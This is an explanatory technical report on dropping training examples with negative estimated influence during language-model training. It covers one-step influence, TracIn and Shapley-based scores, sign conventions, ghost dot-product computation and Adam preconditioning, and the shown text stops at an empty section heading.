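# Discarding training examples with negative estimated influence while a language model trains

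## Training batches, gradients and the idea of influence

Language models learn from very large collections of text, and some of that text makes them worse at what their developers want them to do. To reduce this harm, some training methods estimate at each step whether learning from each example in the current batch will raise or lower the model's error on a chosen set of other examples, called the target set. They then drop the examples that seem likely to raise the error, or give them less weight.

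Most published experiments rank the examples in a batch by estimated influence and keep a fixed share, called the selection ratio, rather than discarding exactly those with negative estimates. A small share means discarding some examples with positive estimates, and a large one can mean keeping some with negative estimates. Both rules use the same estimate, and understanding it requires knowing how an ordinary training step works.

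### One training step

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

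The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would increase if that parameter were raised slightly. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Suppose the training program draws 64 passages. These form the batch, or the candidate batch if the method may drop some of them before the update. The model predicts every token of every passage, and the program computes the losses. Backpropagation then computes the gradients of these losses by applying the chain rule backwards through the model's layers. The program averages the 64 gradients, multiplies the average by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Then it draws 64 more passages and repeats the process, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A selection method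 chooses which passages to drop after the draw and before the subtraction. The usual baseline, full-batch training, updates on all 64 passages.

The optimizer is the rule that converts a gradient into a parameter change. Plain SGD uses the gradient directly. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. Much of the theory of influence assumes plain SGD, so it differs from practice when a model is trained with Adam.

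Developers usually train language models in stages. Pre-training starts from random parameters and uses a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from there on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose. Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning in which each example pairs a request with a good response. The loss counts only the tokens of the response, as Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*. The request serves only as input, so an example's gradient, and therefore its estimated influence, comes from the loss on the response alone.

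Held-out data is text that the model never trains on. Developers keep it back because a model can lower its training loss by memorizing, which can only be detected on unseen text. The target set is held-out data used to choose training examples. Papers often call it the validation set or the proxy set. This use means it is no longer a neutral test, so a fair comparison needs another held-out set that was not used for selection.

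### What would have happened without the example

An example's influence is the loss on a target set after an update without it, minus the loss after an update with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3.200 before a step and 3.190 after an update on a batch of eight passages. If the same starting model is updated on every passage except the fifth, the loss is 3.188. Passage five therefore has an influence of 3.188 − 3.190 = −0.002, which makes it harmful. If leaving out passage two instead gives 3.195, passage two has an influence of +0.005. The full batch still improved the model, so a useful batch can contain a harmful example.

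The example above concerns one step. Researchers often use "influence" to mean a different comparison, and much confusion comes from treating the two as the same.

The classic way to measure an example's influence is to compare training with and without it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point". Answering this directly means deleting the point and retraining, which requires one full training run per example. The result can also mislead when the data contains copies, because deleting one of five identical passages may change almost nothing even though the five together matter a good deal. The comparison also ignores the order of the training data. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, object that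 large language models often see each example just once, in a particular order that affects what each example contributes.

Their alternative, which goes back to work by Hara and colleagues in 2019, removes the example only from the single step where it occurred. Every later step uses the same batches in the same order, and the two runs are compared at the end. A passage's influence can therefore depend on when it occurs in training. In their example, an early passage on quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many similar passages follow, because the model learns the same thing from the later ones.

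Selection during training generally estimates an example's influence from the target-set loss immediately after a single step, since the rest of the run has not happened yet. This immediate effect may differ from the final effect. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that a selector that appears to work well at the current stage can slow later adaptation. In reinforcement learning, the model's own behavior can determine what data it sees next, so removing an example can change the later data as well as the later parameters. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes this case from replaying a fixed stream of data.

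A third comparison starts from a finished model. Estimating what each example did during training requires saved copies of the parameters from along the way, called checkpoints. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, point out that there is no way to "go back in time" from a final model. They instead train the model a little further, once with the example and once without it, and measure the difference. This gives the model's present sensitivity to the example, which may differ from the example's past contribution. Many well-known methods work after training in this way, and *Traceprop* (2026) puts their preparation at one or two extra passes over the training set, often more than the fine-tuning itself requires.

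The one-step comparison is the natural choice for deciding which examples to drop from the current batch. The other two comparisons still matter because the methods were developed from them.

### From hard examples to gradient products

An early method for choosing examples during training used no target set. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, ranked all training examples from highest to lowest by their most recently recorded loss and drew each with a probability that fell exponentially with its rank. At a selection pressure of 100, the example with the highest loss was 100 times as likely to enter a batch as the one with the lowest. The model saw low-loss examples less often, but none were permanently discarded. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training went about five times faster with both optimizers they tried.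 Because the recorded losses became outdated as the model changed, they had to be recomputed periodically to maintain the speedup for the whole run, which was expected to add about 20% more time.

A high loss shows that an example is hard for the model, but not that learning it would help with anything else. A page of garbled text, for instance, will have a high loss for as long as it stays in the data. In their NeurIPS 2024 paper on the *GREATS* method, Wang, Wu and colleagues criticize rules that favor high-loss examples for this reason, and note that these rules sometimes do worse than choosing at random.

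Koh and Liang used influence functions, a classic tool from robust statistics. They asked how the fitted model would shift if an example's weight in the training loss rose by a vanishingly small amount, rather than deleting the example and retraining. If the model is exactly at the minimum of a training loss that curves upward in every direction, the effect on the test loss can be calculated without retraining. The formula combines the gradient of the test loss, the inverse of the Hessian, and the gradient of the example's loss. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Loosely, where the loss curves more sharply, moving the parameters raises the loss on the other training examples more, so reweighting one example shifts the model less.

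The Hessian in the middle term can change whether an example appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 and looked at a test image of a 7. Every training image of a 7 appeared helpful when they left out the Hessian, but many turned out to be harmful when they included it. The one-step comparison has no such term and doesn't need one for plain SGD, because removing an example from a batch doesn't affect the other examples' gradients until later steps.

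Large language models do not meet the conditions of the derivation, because their loss surfaces are not bowl-shaped and their developers stop training well before any exact minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) concluded in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that in neural networks the formula estimates something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

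TracIn removed the requirement that the model be at a minimum of the loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020, usually cited as Pruthi et al.) starts with an idealized run that uses one example per step. Any fall in the test loss at a step is then credited to that step's example, and the credits for all examples add up exactly to the total fall over training. With real batches, there is no obvious way to divide the fall among the examples in a batch, so TracIn approximates each example's credit as the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the test gradient (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). This product is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way. An example's TracIn score is the sum of these products over every step that used it.

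The idealized version required the test examples before training started, but someone who wants to explain a surprising prediction doesn't have them by then. Garima and colleagues computed the products at saved checkpoints instead. Selection during training does not have this problem, because the developer picks the target set in advance.

Two later methods build on the same product. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. In-Run Data Shapley applies this rule to the change in target-set loss at each step, and its simplest approximation reduces to the TracIn product. GREATS starts with the product as each example's score, then picks examples from each candidate batch one at a time,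 lowering the scores of those that resemble the ones already picked. It stops at a fixed number, so it keeps a fixed share of each batch, and the sign of an example's estimated influence does not decide whether it stays.

### Positive means helpful

In this report, an example's influence score is the estimated decrease in target-set loss from including that example in an update. A negative score means that including the example is expected to raise the loss.

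Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang differentiate the test loss with respect to an example's weight, so a helpful example has negative influence. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the same formula with the opposite sign and mention the change in a footnote. Wang, Song and colleagues use opposite signs for the whole-run and single-step comparisons, which they define within a few pages of each other.

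| Source | Quantity | Sign of a helpful example |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Rate of change of test loss as the example gains weight | Negative |
| Garima and colleagues | Fall in test loss over the steps that used the example | Positive |
| Wang and colleagues, whole run | Loss with the example minus loss without it | Negative |
| Wang and colleagues, single step | Loss without the example minus loss with it | Positive |
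| Wang and colleagues, In-Run Data Shapley | Loss after the step minus loss before it | Negative in the formulas |
| Wang and colleagues, GREATS | Loss before the step minus loss after it | Positive |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Koh and Liang's formula with the sign flipped | Positive |

The In-Run Data Shapley paper defines utility as a change in loss, so helpful examples have negative values in every formula that follows. However, the text describes removing "negatively valued" data, meaning harmful data. Anyone who implemented the formula as printed and then discarded every example with a value below zero would remove the helpful examples and train on the rest.

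### Filtering once or at every step

Offline selection chooses the data before training begins. *DataFlex* (2026) notes that it is easy to deploy and adds no time to the training run. One filtered collection can also serve many runs. Online selection chooses data during training, scoring each candidate batch with the model's current parameters. Offline selection can also use scores computed during a training run. For example, Wang, Mittal and colleagues cleaned a dataset offline by collecting In-Run Data Shapley values during one run, removing every text with a negative total, and training a new model on the rest.

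The argument for choosing examples at every step is that an example's gradient depends on the model's parameters, which change throughout training. A passage that teaches basic grammar can help a lot when the model has not learned any. Ten thousand steps later, the same passage may no longer help, or it may pull the model away from a specialized target.

There is some direct evidence that this happens. Wang and colleagues tracked In-Run Data Shapley values while training a small GPT-2 model on the Pile, a large public text collection, with a piece of mathematical writing as the target. The value of general web pages was positive for the first few iterations, then quickly turned negative and finally settled near zero. They interpret the curve as showing that the model learns the basics from general text first, but the result comes from one small model and one target text. There is a similar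 hint from images. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for wrongly labelled pictures, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one.

Wang, Song and colleagues tested how much the timing of selection matters on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on 1% of the Pile. They chose batches by how similar their gradients were to those of the Pile's validation set, and did not drop examples by the sign of their influence. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long middle stretch, and higher again towards the end. Selecting only in the early and late periods, which made up less than half the run, worked about as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 4% or less of the run gave roughly half the gain. The result supports adapting selection to the stage of training,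 but suggests that careful selection helps very little for much of a run.

Online selection adds substantial overhead to every training run, whereas an offline filter only has to run once. *DAiSy* (November 2026) still identifies computation and memory overhead as the obstacle to using existing online pipelines at production scale. Much of this overhead comes from needing information about each example's own gradient, when an ordinary update needs only the average.

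## Deriving an example's influence on one training step

Measuring one-step influence exactly would be simple but slow. For a batch of 64 passages, the training program would make one trial update with all of them and 64 more that each leave one out, measuring the target-set loss after each update. Trying every group of passages to find the best one to keep would be infeasible, since 64 passages form about 18 billion billion groups. A Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value near a point from its derivatives at that point, replaces these trials with arithmetic on gradients.

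### The first-order score

Write w for the model's current parameters, L(w) for the target-set loss and η for the learning rate. Let S be any subset of the candidate batch, and let G(S) be the sum of the gradients of the examples in S. Plain SGD on S alone moves the parameters from w to w − ηG(S), so the target-set loss falls by

U(S) = L(w) − L(w − ηG(S)).

In the GREATS paper, Wang and colleagues call this quantity the utility of S.

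Now let v be the gradient of the target-set loss at w. If the parameters move by a small amount d, the loss changes by about v·d. Here d is −ηG(S), and the two minus signs cancel:

U(S) ≈ η v·G(S) = the sum of η v·g over the examples in S,

where g is the gradient of one example. Each example's influence score is therefore η v·g, which is the TracIn product. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents". The error of the approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate halves the score but cuts the error to about a quarter.

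Take an invented model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and a target gradient of (2, 1). The batch holds three examples.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.30 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −0.15 |

The predicted fall in target-set loss is 0.25 with all three examples and 0.40 without C, and no other subset does better. The whole argument for discarding exactly the negative examples is that the prediction is a sum, so leaving out every negative term makes it as large as possible. A rule that keeps one example in three would keep only A, for a predicted fall of 0.30, and lose the 0.10 from B.

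### The second-order term

At first order, two copies of A would score 0.30 each and promise 0.60 together. In practice the second copy usually gains less, because the first has already moved the parameters to where the loss is less steep in that direction. The next term of the expansion allows for this:

U(S) ≈ η v·G(S) − ½η² G(S)·HG(S).

H is the Hessian of the target-set loss, whereas Koh and Liang's formula uses the Hessian of the training loss. Expanding the last term gives one piece for every pair of examples, equal to −η² g·Hg′ for a pair with gradients g and g′. Where the loss curves upward, this piece is negative for two examples that push the model in the same direction, so their combined influence is less than the sum of their separate scores. It is positive for two that push in opposite directions. If the loss curves downward along the direction two examples share, the signs reverse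 and similar examples reinforce each other.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pairwise structure in the effect of adding or removing a group of examples and retraining to the minimum. The paper works through the case of logistic regression, a simple classifier in which an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the prediction error. Two similar inputs with the same label have overlapping effects. If their labels differ, they help more together than their separate effects would suggest, because they show where the boundary between the labels lies.

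The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so online methods do not compute it in full. GREATS can replace it with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss has curvature 1 in every direction. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the Hessian's diagonal entries often dominate the others, especially near a minimum. This is a weak justification, because the diagonal entries can dominate without being equal to each other or close to 1. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) make the same substitution in *OPUS*, another method for choosing pre-training data at every step. They call the first-order term "alignment" and the second-order term a "redundancy penalty".

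With an identity Hessian, the correction in the three-example batch is small. The gradients of A, B and C add up to (1, 0.5), whose dot product with itself is 1.25, so the correction lowers the predicted fall from 0.25 to about 0.244. The gradients of A and B add up to (2, 0), and the correction lowers the predicted fall from 0.40 to 0.380. Leaving out C still looks right, though the correction reduces the gain from 0.150 to 0.136.

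### Dividing the change among the examples

When examples interact, an example's contribution depends on which others are already in the update. Adding C to an empty update changes the predicted fall by −0.156. Adding it after A changes the fall by −0.151, after B by −0.141, and after both by −0.136. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the examples could be added. Three examples have six possible orders. C comes first in two, last in two, second after A in one, and second after B in one, so its Shapley value is −0.146.

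The reason to use this average is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions at once. An example that never changes anything gets zero. Examples that always contribute equally get equal values. If two utilities are added, each example's values for them are added too. The values of all the examples add up to the total for the whole batch.

At first order, the averaging does nothing. An example adds η v·g whichever others came before it, so every entry in the average is the same and the Shapley value is simply the dot-product score. At second order, the example's interaction with another counts only in the orders where the other came first, which is half of them. The Shapley value therefore includes half of each interaction:

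η v·g − ½η² g·HG(B),

where G(B) is the sum over the whole batch. This is the closed form that Wang and colleagues derive for In-Run Data Shapley, with the signs turned round so that positive means helpful. No enumeration of orders is necessary. In the worked batch it gives 0.2925 for A, 0.0975 for B and −0.14625 for C, which add up to the predicted fall of 0.24375.

A selection rule needs the effect of dropping one example and keeping the rest, which can differ from that example's fair share of the credit. For C that figure is −0.136, with interactions counted in full. The difference is harmless here, but it can change the sign. Suppose a model has one parameter, with a target gradient of 1, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the batch is three copies of an example whose gradient is 5. One copy alone lowers the loss by 0.375, two lower it by 0.5, and three lower it by only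 0.375 because the third overshoots the minimum. Each copy has a Shapley value of +0.125, yet dropping any one of them would lower the loss by a further 0.125. Dropping all three for that reason would lose the batch's entire 0.375 reduction in loss.

### Adding the scores over a run

Because Shapley values add when utilities add, an example's value for a whole run is the sum of its values at each step, with zero for every step whose batch did not include it. For the same reason, an example's score against a target set is the sum of its scores against the set's members. The values of all the training examples sum to the total fall in target-set loss during the run, apart from the error of the expansion.

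A passage's total influence can have a different sign from its influence at individual steps. A passage that scores +0.004 early on and −0.001 at three later visits has a total of +0.001. A filter applied after the run would keep it, but an online rule would drop it at three of the four steps. This rarely happens in pre-training that goes through the data once, since most passages have only one score.

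An example's total describes only the run that took place, because each step's utility is calculated from the parameters that run had reached by then, after training on all the data, including the example in question. A negative total therefore does not imply that a run without the example would have ended with a lower loss. Only an experiment can show whether removing the negative examples improves a new run.

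### When a negative score justifies dropping an example

For a single small step of plain SGD, with one target set and the current parameters, a clearly negative score means that leaving out the example should lower the target-set loss. This holds only if several quantities stay fixed, and changing almost any of them can make C worth keeping.

The least conspicuous is the size of the update. The derivation adds up gradients, while real training programs average them. In a footnote to the In-Run Data Shapley paper, Wang and colleagues fold the batch size into the learning rate, which works as long as the program always divides by the same number. If it divides by the number of examples it kept, dropping one gives the others more weight. The predicted fall is then 0.083 with all three examples, 0.20 with A and B, and 0.30 with A alone. B should therefore be dropped despite its positive score,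 because keeping an example now helps only if its score is above the average of the others kept. Methods that keep a fixed number of examples avoid this problem because their divisor never changes.

The length of the step also affects whether dropping an example helps. The gradients of A, B and C add up to exactly half the target gradient, so the full batch pushes the model in the best possible direction. Without C, the sum is nearly 80% longer but points partly off course. C scores negative because it shortens the step, even though it also corrects the direction. Many training programs clip gradients, scaling down any batch gradient longer than a set limit, which Wang and colleagues set at 1 in the *OPUS* pre-training runs. With that limit applied here, dropping C makes the update worse, because the first-order prediction is a fall of 0.224 with C and 0.200 without it. Adam also stops the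 examples' influences from simply adding up, though Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, approximately restore the sum by holding the optimizer's running averages fixed while scoring.

A step also has to be small compared with the curvature of the target-set loss. Suppose that loss curves 20 times as sharply along the first parameter as the identity Hessian assumes. The second-order approximation then predicts a fall of 0.149 with all three examples, but no fall with only A and B, because the step overshoots without C. This is an extreme case. On a small GPT-2 model, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order prediction of a step's loss change was generally within 10% of the actual change. But even when the error in the total is that small, an example's score could still have the wrong sign if it is close to zero.

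Curvature is also why examples with negative scores need not be harmful as a group. Consider a batch with 30 copies of C and 30 copies of its mirror image, an example with gradient (1, −0.5). Everything cancels, and full-batch training leaves the model where it was. Each copy of C scores −0.15, so at first order dropping all 30 should lower the loss by 4.5. With a curvature of one in every direction, this is what happens instead:

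| Copies of C dropped | First-order prediction of the fall in loss | Fall in loss with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.144 |
| 12 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 3.60 | 0 |
| 30 | 4.50 | −1.125 |

Dropping any single copy is correct if the others stay, but dropping them all moves the model well past the minimum and leaves the loss higher than before. The numbers make this objection look somewhat stronger than it is, because they use summed gradients. A program that averaged gradients over the original 60 examples would need 60 times the learning rate to produce the same reversal.

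The general point does not depend on these numbers. Heo and colleagues note, for their retraining version, that individual influences add up because of the first-order approximation, and that the true effects need not. For a cluster of near-copies, the predicted benefit of removal grows in proportion to the cluster's size, but the correction to that prediction grows faster.

Some evidence suggests that interactions matter at realistic batch sizes. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* that individual and group influences diverge after about a hundred pre-training examples, which is less than one modern batch. They chose sets of a given size and did not test the sign rule. They also measured the influence of a pair by training on one example and then the other, so their interactions include effects between successive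 updates as well as curvature within one. The predictor they fit to these measurements starts from the assumption that the second example adds nothing if its internal representation in the predictor is identical to the first's, its full individual influence if the two are unrelated, and twice that if they are opposite.

The score depends on the purpose of training only through v, the target gradient. Suppose a second task has a target gradient of (0.5, 2). Against that task A scores 0.25, B scores −0.15 and C scores 0.05, so B and C switch signs. If the developer adds the two tasks' losses together, B and C both score negative, at −0.05 and −0.10. Calling an example harmful therefore means that it raises the loss on one chosen set of texts. Wang and colleagues concede in the GREATS paper that lowering this loss may not improve performance on the tasks developers care about. The target gradient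 is also usually an estimate. *OPUS* draws eight target sequences at each step, and its selection rule keeps a fixed share of the candidates by weighted random draws, partly because always taking the highest scores would rely too heavily on a noisy direction.

Both v and g are computed at the current parameters, and the derivation covers only one step. In work on the order of training data, Wang and colleagues approximate an example's effect on the loss at the end of the run. Their formula replaces the current target gradient with the final one and multiplies the example's gradient by a factor (I − ηH) for each later step, where I is the identity matrix and H is now the Hessian of the training loss on that step's batch. Each factor shrinks the difference the example made to the parameters along directions in which the later batch's loss curves gently upward. If the difference shrinks by 1%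 per step, about 5% of it remains after 300 steps.

The shrinkage differs between directions, so it can change the sign of an example's influence. Suppose later training removes 90% of the difference C made to the first parameter and none of the difference it made to the second, and the final target gradient is still (2, 1). C's influence on the final loss is then 0.1 × (−0.2 + 0.5) = +0.03, so dropping C would raise the final loss even though it would lower the loss now.

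*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* classes the longer formula, along with In-Run Data Shapley, as a form of replay. Even this formula keeps the later batches fixed, a condition that online selection does not fully satisfy. The candidates may arrive in the same order, but the next step's scores depend on the parameters this step produces, so dropping C now can change which examples the rule keeps later.

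## Computing the scores while the model trains

A first-order influence score requires the dot product of each candidate's gradient with the target gradient. An ordinary training step doesn't compute this dot product, because backpropagation doesn't produce a separate gradient for each example. In each layer, one large matrix multiplication computes the contributions of every token in the batch and outputs only their sum. GPUs are fast largely because they do this kind of work in bulk.

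The direct approach is to run backpropagation on each example separately, so 64 candidates require 64 small passes instead of one large one. In the In-Run Data Shapley paper, Wang and colleagues estimate that this would slow training by a factor of at least the batch size.

Keeping the separate gradients also takes a lot of memory. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, so one gradient takes about 0.5 GB in 4-byte numbers, and 16 take about 8 GB. Ding and colleagues found that direct scoring of 16-passage batches raised peak memory by almost exactly this amount, from 5.2 GB to 13.0 GB. At the same precision, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 28 GB for each example's gradient.

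### The ghost dot-product

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. Take a layer with input a, weights W and output s = aW. The forward pass computes a, and the backward pass computes the output error b, the rate at which the example's loss changes with each entry of s. Raising the weight in row j and column k by a small amount changes output k by a_j times that amount, so the loss changes at the rate a_j × b_k. The example's gradient for this layer is therefore the outer product of a and b, a table of every entry of a multiplied by every entry of b.

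Suppose a candidate has input (1, 2) and output error (3, 1), and a target example has input (2, 1) and output error (1, −1). The candidate's gradient is a table with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the target's has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up gives 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. There is a shorter way to get the same answer. The dot product of the two inputs is 4, the dot product of the two errors is 2, and 4 × 2 = 8. This always works, because the sum over rows and columns splits into a sum over rows times a sum over columns:

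(a ⊗ b) · (a′ ⊗ b′) = (a · a′)(b · b′).

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, has layers with 1,600 inputs and 6,400 outputs. The gradient of one such layer has 10.24 million entries, but the shortcut takes about 8,000 multiplications and never builds the gradient. Wang and colleagues call the shortcut the ghost dot-product and adapted it from "ghost clipping", which finds the length of each example's gradient in a similar way. Ghost clipping comes from differential privacy (training that limits what a model can reveal about any one example).

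A full scoring step goes as follows:

1. The program adds the target examples to the candidate batch and runs the forward pass, keeping the inputs to each layer.
2. It backpropagates the sum of all the losses. No example's loss depends on another example's activations, so each output error is the same as if the example had been alone.
3. In each layer, it computes the two small dot products for each candidate and the target, and multiplies them. Adding the results over all layers and multiplying by the learning rate gives the influence score.
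4. It builds the parameter update from the stored inputs and errors of the candidates only, so the model does not train on the target examples.

The last step needs no further backward pass. Wang and colleagues use it to update the model on the whole batch, but a selection method could leave out the dropped candidates in this step.

The same backward pass also provides the dot product of every pair of candidates' gradients. In GREATS, Wang and colleagues call this technique the "ghost inner-product". The second-order correction needs only these dot products if the identity matrix replaces the Hessian, as GREATS allows. Using the actual Hessian takes a second backward pass.

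### Token sequences and LoRA adapters

The formula above covers an example that passes through the layer once. A passage of T tokens passes through it T times, once per position, and its gradient is the sum of T outer products. The dot product of two passages' gradients therefore has a term for every pair of positions, one from each passage:

the sum over t and u of (a_t · a′_u)(b_t · b′_u).

The program can fill one T-by-T table with the dot products of the inputs and another with those of the errors, multiply the tables entry by entry, and add up the results. Long passages need large tables, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. At 1,024 tokens, the two tables hold 2.1 million numbers. The largest weight matrices in GPT-2 Small's repeated blocks have 2.36 million entries and the smallest have 0.59 million, so the tables take slightly less memory than an example's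 gradient for the largest matrices, but more for the smallest. To save memory, the program can use the tables when 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the layer, and otherwise form each example's gradient for that one layer, use it and discard it. Both methods need only one backward pass.

Fine-tuning often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a layer's original weight matrix, W, and trains a small adapter made of two thin matrices, P and Q. For an input a, the layer's output becomes aW + aPQ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 8, P and Q have 65,536 weights in total, while W has 16.8 million. Because W is frozen, only the gradients of P and Q count towards the score.

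Each thin matrix is a linear layer, so the ghost dot-product applies to both. P has input a and output error bQᵀ, and Q has input aP and output error b. But P's gradient has only 32,768 entries, so for passages longer than 128 tokens, forming each example's adapter gradients directly takes less memory than the ghost dot-product. LoRA usually starts with Q at zero, which makes P's gradient zero at the first step, so the first scores depend only on Q's gradient.

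### Measured speed

Wang and colleagues timed the ghost and direct methods while training GPT-2 Small on one A100 data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory. They computed scores but dropped no examples.

| Method | Examples per second | Time per example, relative to regular training |
|---|---|---|
| Regular training | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| First-order scores, ghost | 70.5 | 1.08 |
| Second-order scores, ghost | 34.4 | 2.2 |
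| First-order scores, direct | 4.2 | 18 |
| Second-order scores, direct | 1.8 | 42 |

First-order scoring added about 8% to the training time. Second-order scoring with the Hessian more than doubled it, a large increase for a correction that is often small. The paper describes the ghost methods as more than 30 times faster than the direct ones, but its measurements show speedups of about 17 times for first-order scores and 19 times for second-order scores.

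### Why the optimizer matters

These scores assume plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. If the first parameter's recent gradients have been five times as large as the second's, Adam multiplies the first entry of each new gradient by a factor one fifth as large as the second's. These factors make up the preconditioner, which can be written here as (0.2, 1).

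The preconditioner changes the direction in which each example moves the model, and so its influence. The three examples from the earlier calculation, with the same target gradient of (2, 1), now give:

| Example | Gradient | After preconditioning | Product with target, SGD | Product with target, preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1) | 3 | 1.4 |
| B | (1, −1) | (0.2, −1) | 1 | −0.6 |
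| C | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.1 |

The scores of B and C have swapped signs. B looked helpful under SGD because of its first entry, to which the optimizer now gives little weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full batch lowers the target-set loss by a predicted 0.09. Dropping C, whose SGD score was negative, shrinks that predicted reduction to 0.08, while dropping B increases it to 0.15.

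The numbers are invented, but the mismatch also occurs in practice. Ding and colleagues found almost no correlation between the values that the same examples received in SGD and Adam runs. A method that scores examples as if the model were training with SGD, when it is training with Adam, may therefore drop the wrong ones.

### Freezing the optimizer's state

Adam's exact preconditioner depends on the current batch. Adam adds the batch's squared gradients to its running average before dividing, so each example slightly changes the scaling of the other examples' gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* and *OPUS* both avoid this dependence by freezing the optimizer's state while they score examples.

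Adam divides its momentum, a running average of gradients, by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. With the history fixed, the new momentum is a constant times the old momentum plus a constant times the current gradient. Ding and colleagues approximate the division by a Taylor expansion around the previous average of squares. Multiplying out gives four terms, and they drop the two that contain the square or cube of the current gradient. One of the remaining terms depends only on history, and the other is the current gradient divided by the scaling from the previous average. They call the result a linearized ghost approximation.

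In *OPUS*, Wang and colleagues give a shorter derivation of the same scaling for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They leave the current batch out of the average of squares from the start. The correction from Ding and colleagues' Taylor expansion appears only in the dropped terms, so both methods have the same formula for the current gradient.

They treat the history term differently, which matters when examples are dropped for having negative scores. The old momentum moves the model whether or not a given example is in the batch, so this movement is not part of any example's influence. *OPUS* discards the term because it is the same for every candidate and cannot change their ranking. Ding and colleagues' formula includes it in each example's score. Suppose the old momentum alone would lower the loss by 0.10. Including this raises the preconditioned scores of A, B and C from 0.14, −0.06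 and 0.01 to 0.24, 0.04 and 0.11. The ranking is unchanged, but B no longer has a negative score. Dropping exactly the examples with negative influence therefore requires leaving the history term out.

Momentum also delays part of each example's effect. With the setting that Wang and colleagues use for GPT-2, once training is well under way, only a fifth of the current gradient enters Adam's momentum at each step. The rest of its effect comes over later steps, as the momentum fades. The score includes only the immediate part, which amounts to assuming that the target gradient and the scaling will stay roughly the same over those steps.

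Freezing works worst at the start of training, when Adam's average of squares contains little history. The current batch makes up about half of that average at the second step and, with common settings, still about a tenth at the tenth step. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between their approximation and the exact Adam-based scores, but only 0.75 when they tested 50 examples during the first ten steps. A program could avoid this problem by training on full batches until the averages settle.

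The simplest form of the ghost shortcut also doesn't work with the preconditioner, because the sum no longer splits into two small dot products when every weight has its own scale. The program can instead apply the scales to the target gradient, which it has to form only once per layer. If M is the rescaled target gradient, a candidate's product at each position is a · (Mb), which takes about as much compute as passing the candidate through the layer once more.

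Adam-aware scoring can still add little to training time and memory. Ding and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small with AdamW on one A100, using batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens without dropping any. Regular training processed 92.4 passages per second, the ghost method 87.9 and the direct method 25.6. The ghost method added less than 1 MB to peak memory. Their direct method was 3.6 times slower than regular training, compared with 18 times slower in the SGD measurements, so the ghost method's advantage depends heavily on how efficiently the direct method is written.

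Muon, a newer optimizer, is harder to linearize. It adjusts the smoothed gradient of a whole weight matrix so that the update is about equally strong in every direction the matrix contains. The adjustment uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which repeatedly applies a fixed polynomial to the matrix. The result depends nonlinearly on the whole batch, and scaling each weight's gradient separately cannot reproduce it.

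Wang and colleagues freeze this operation too. They build a matrix from a reference direction available at the start of the training step, such as the current momentum, and multiply every candidate's gradient by it. This makes the candidates' effects add up again, but the approximation is rougher than the one for AdamW. The paper's frozen formula uses one round of the polynomial, whereas the optimizer runs five. For both optimizers, they precondition only the candidate's gradient when comparing it with the target gradient, because the target gradient describes the slope of the loss, not a movement of the model.

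### Compressing the gradients

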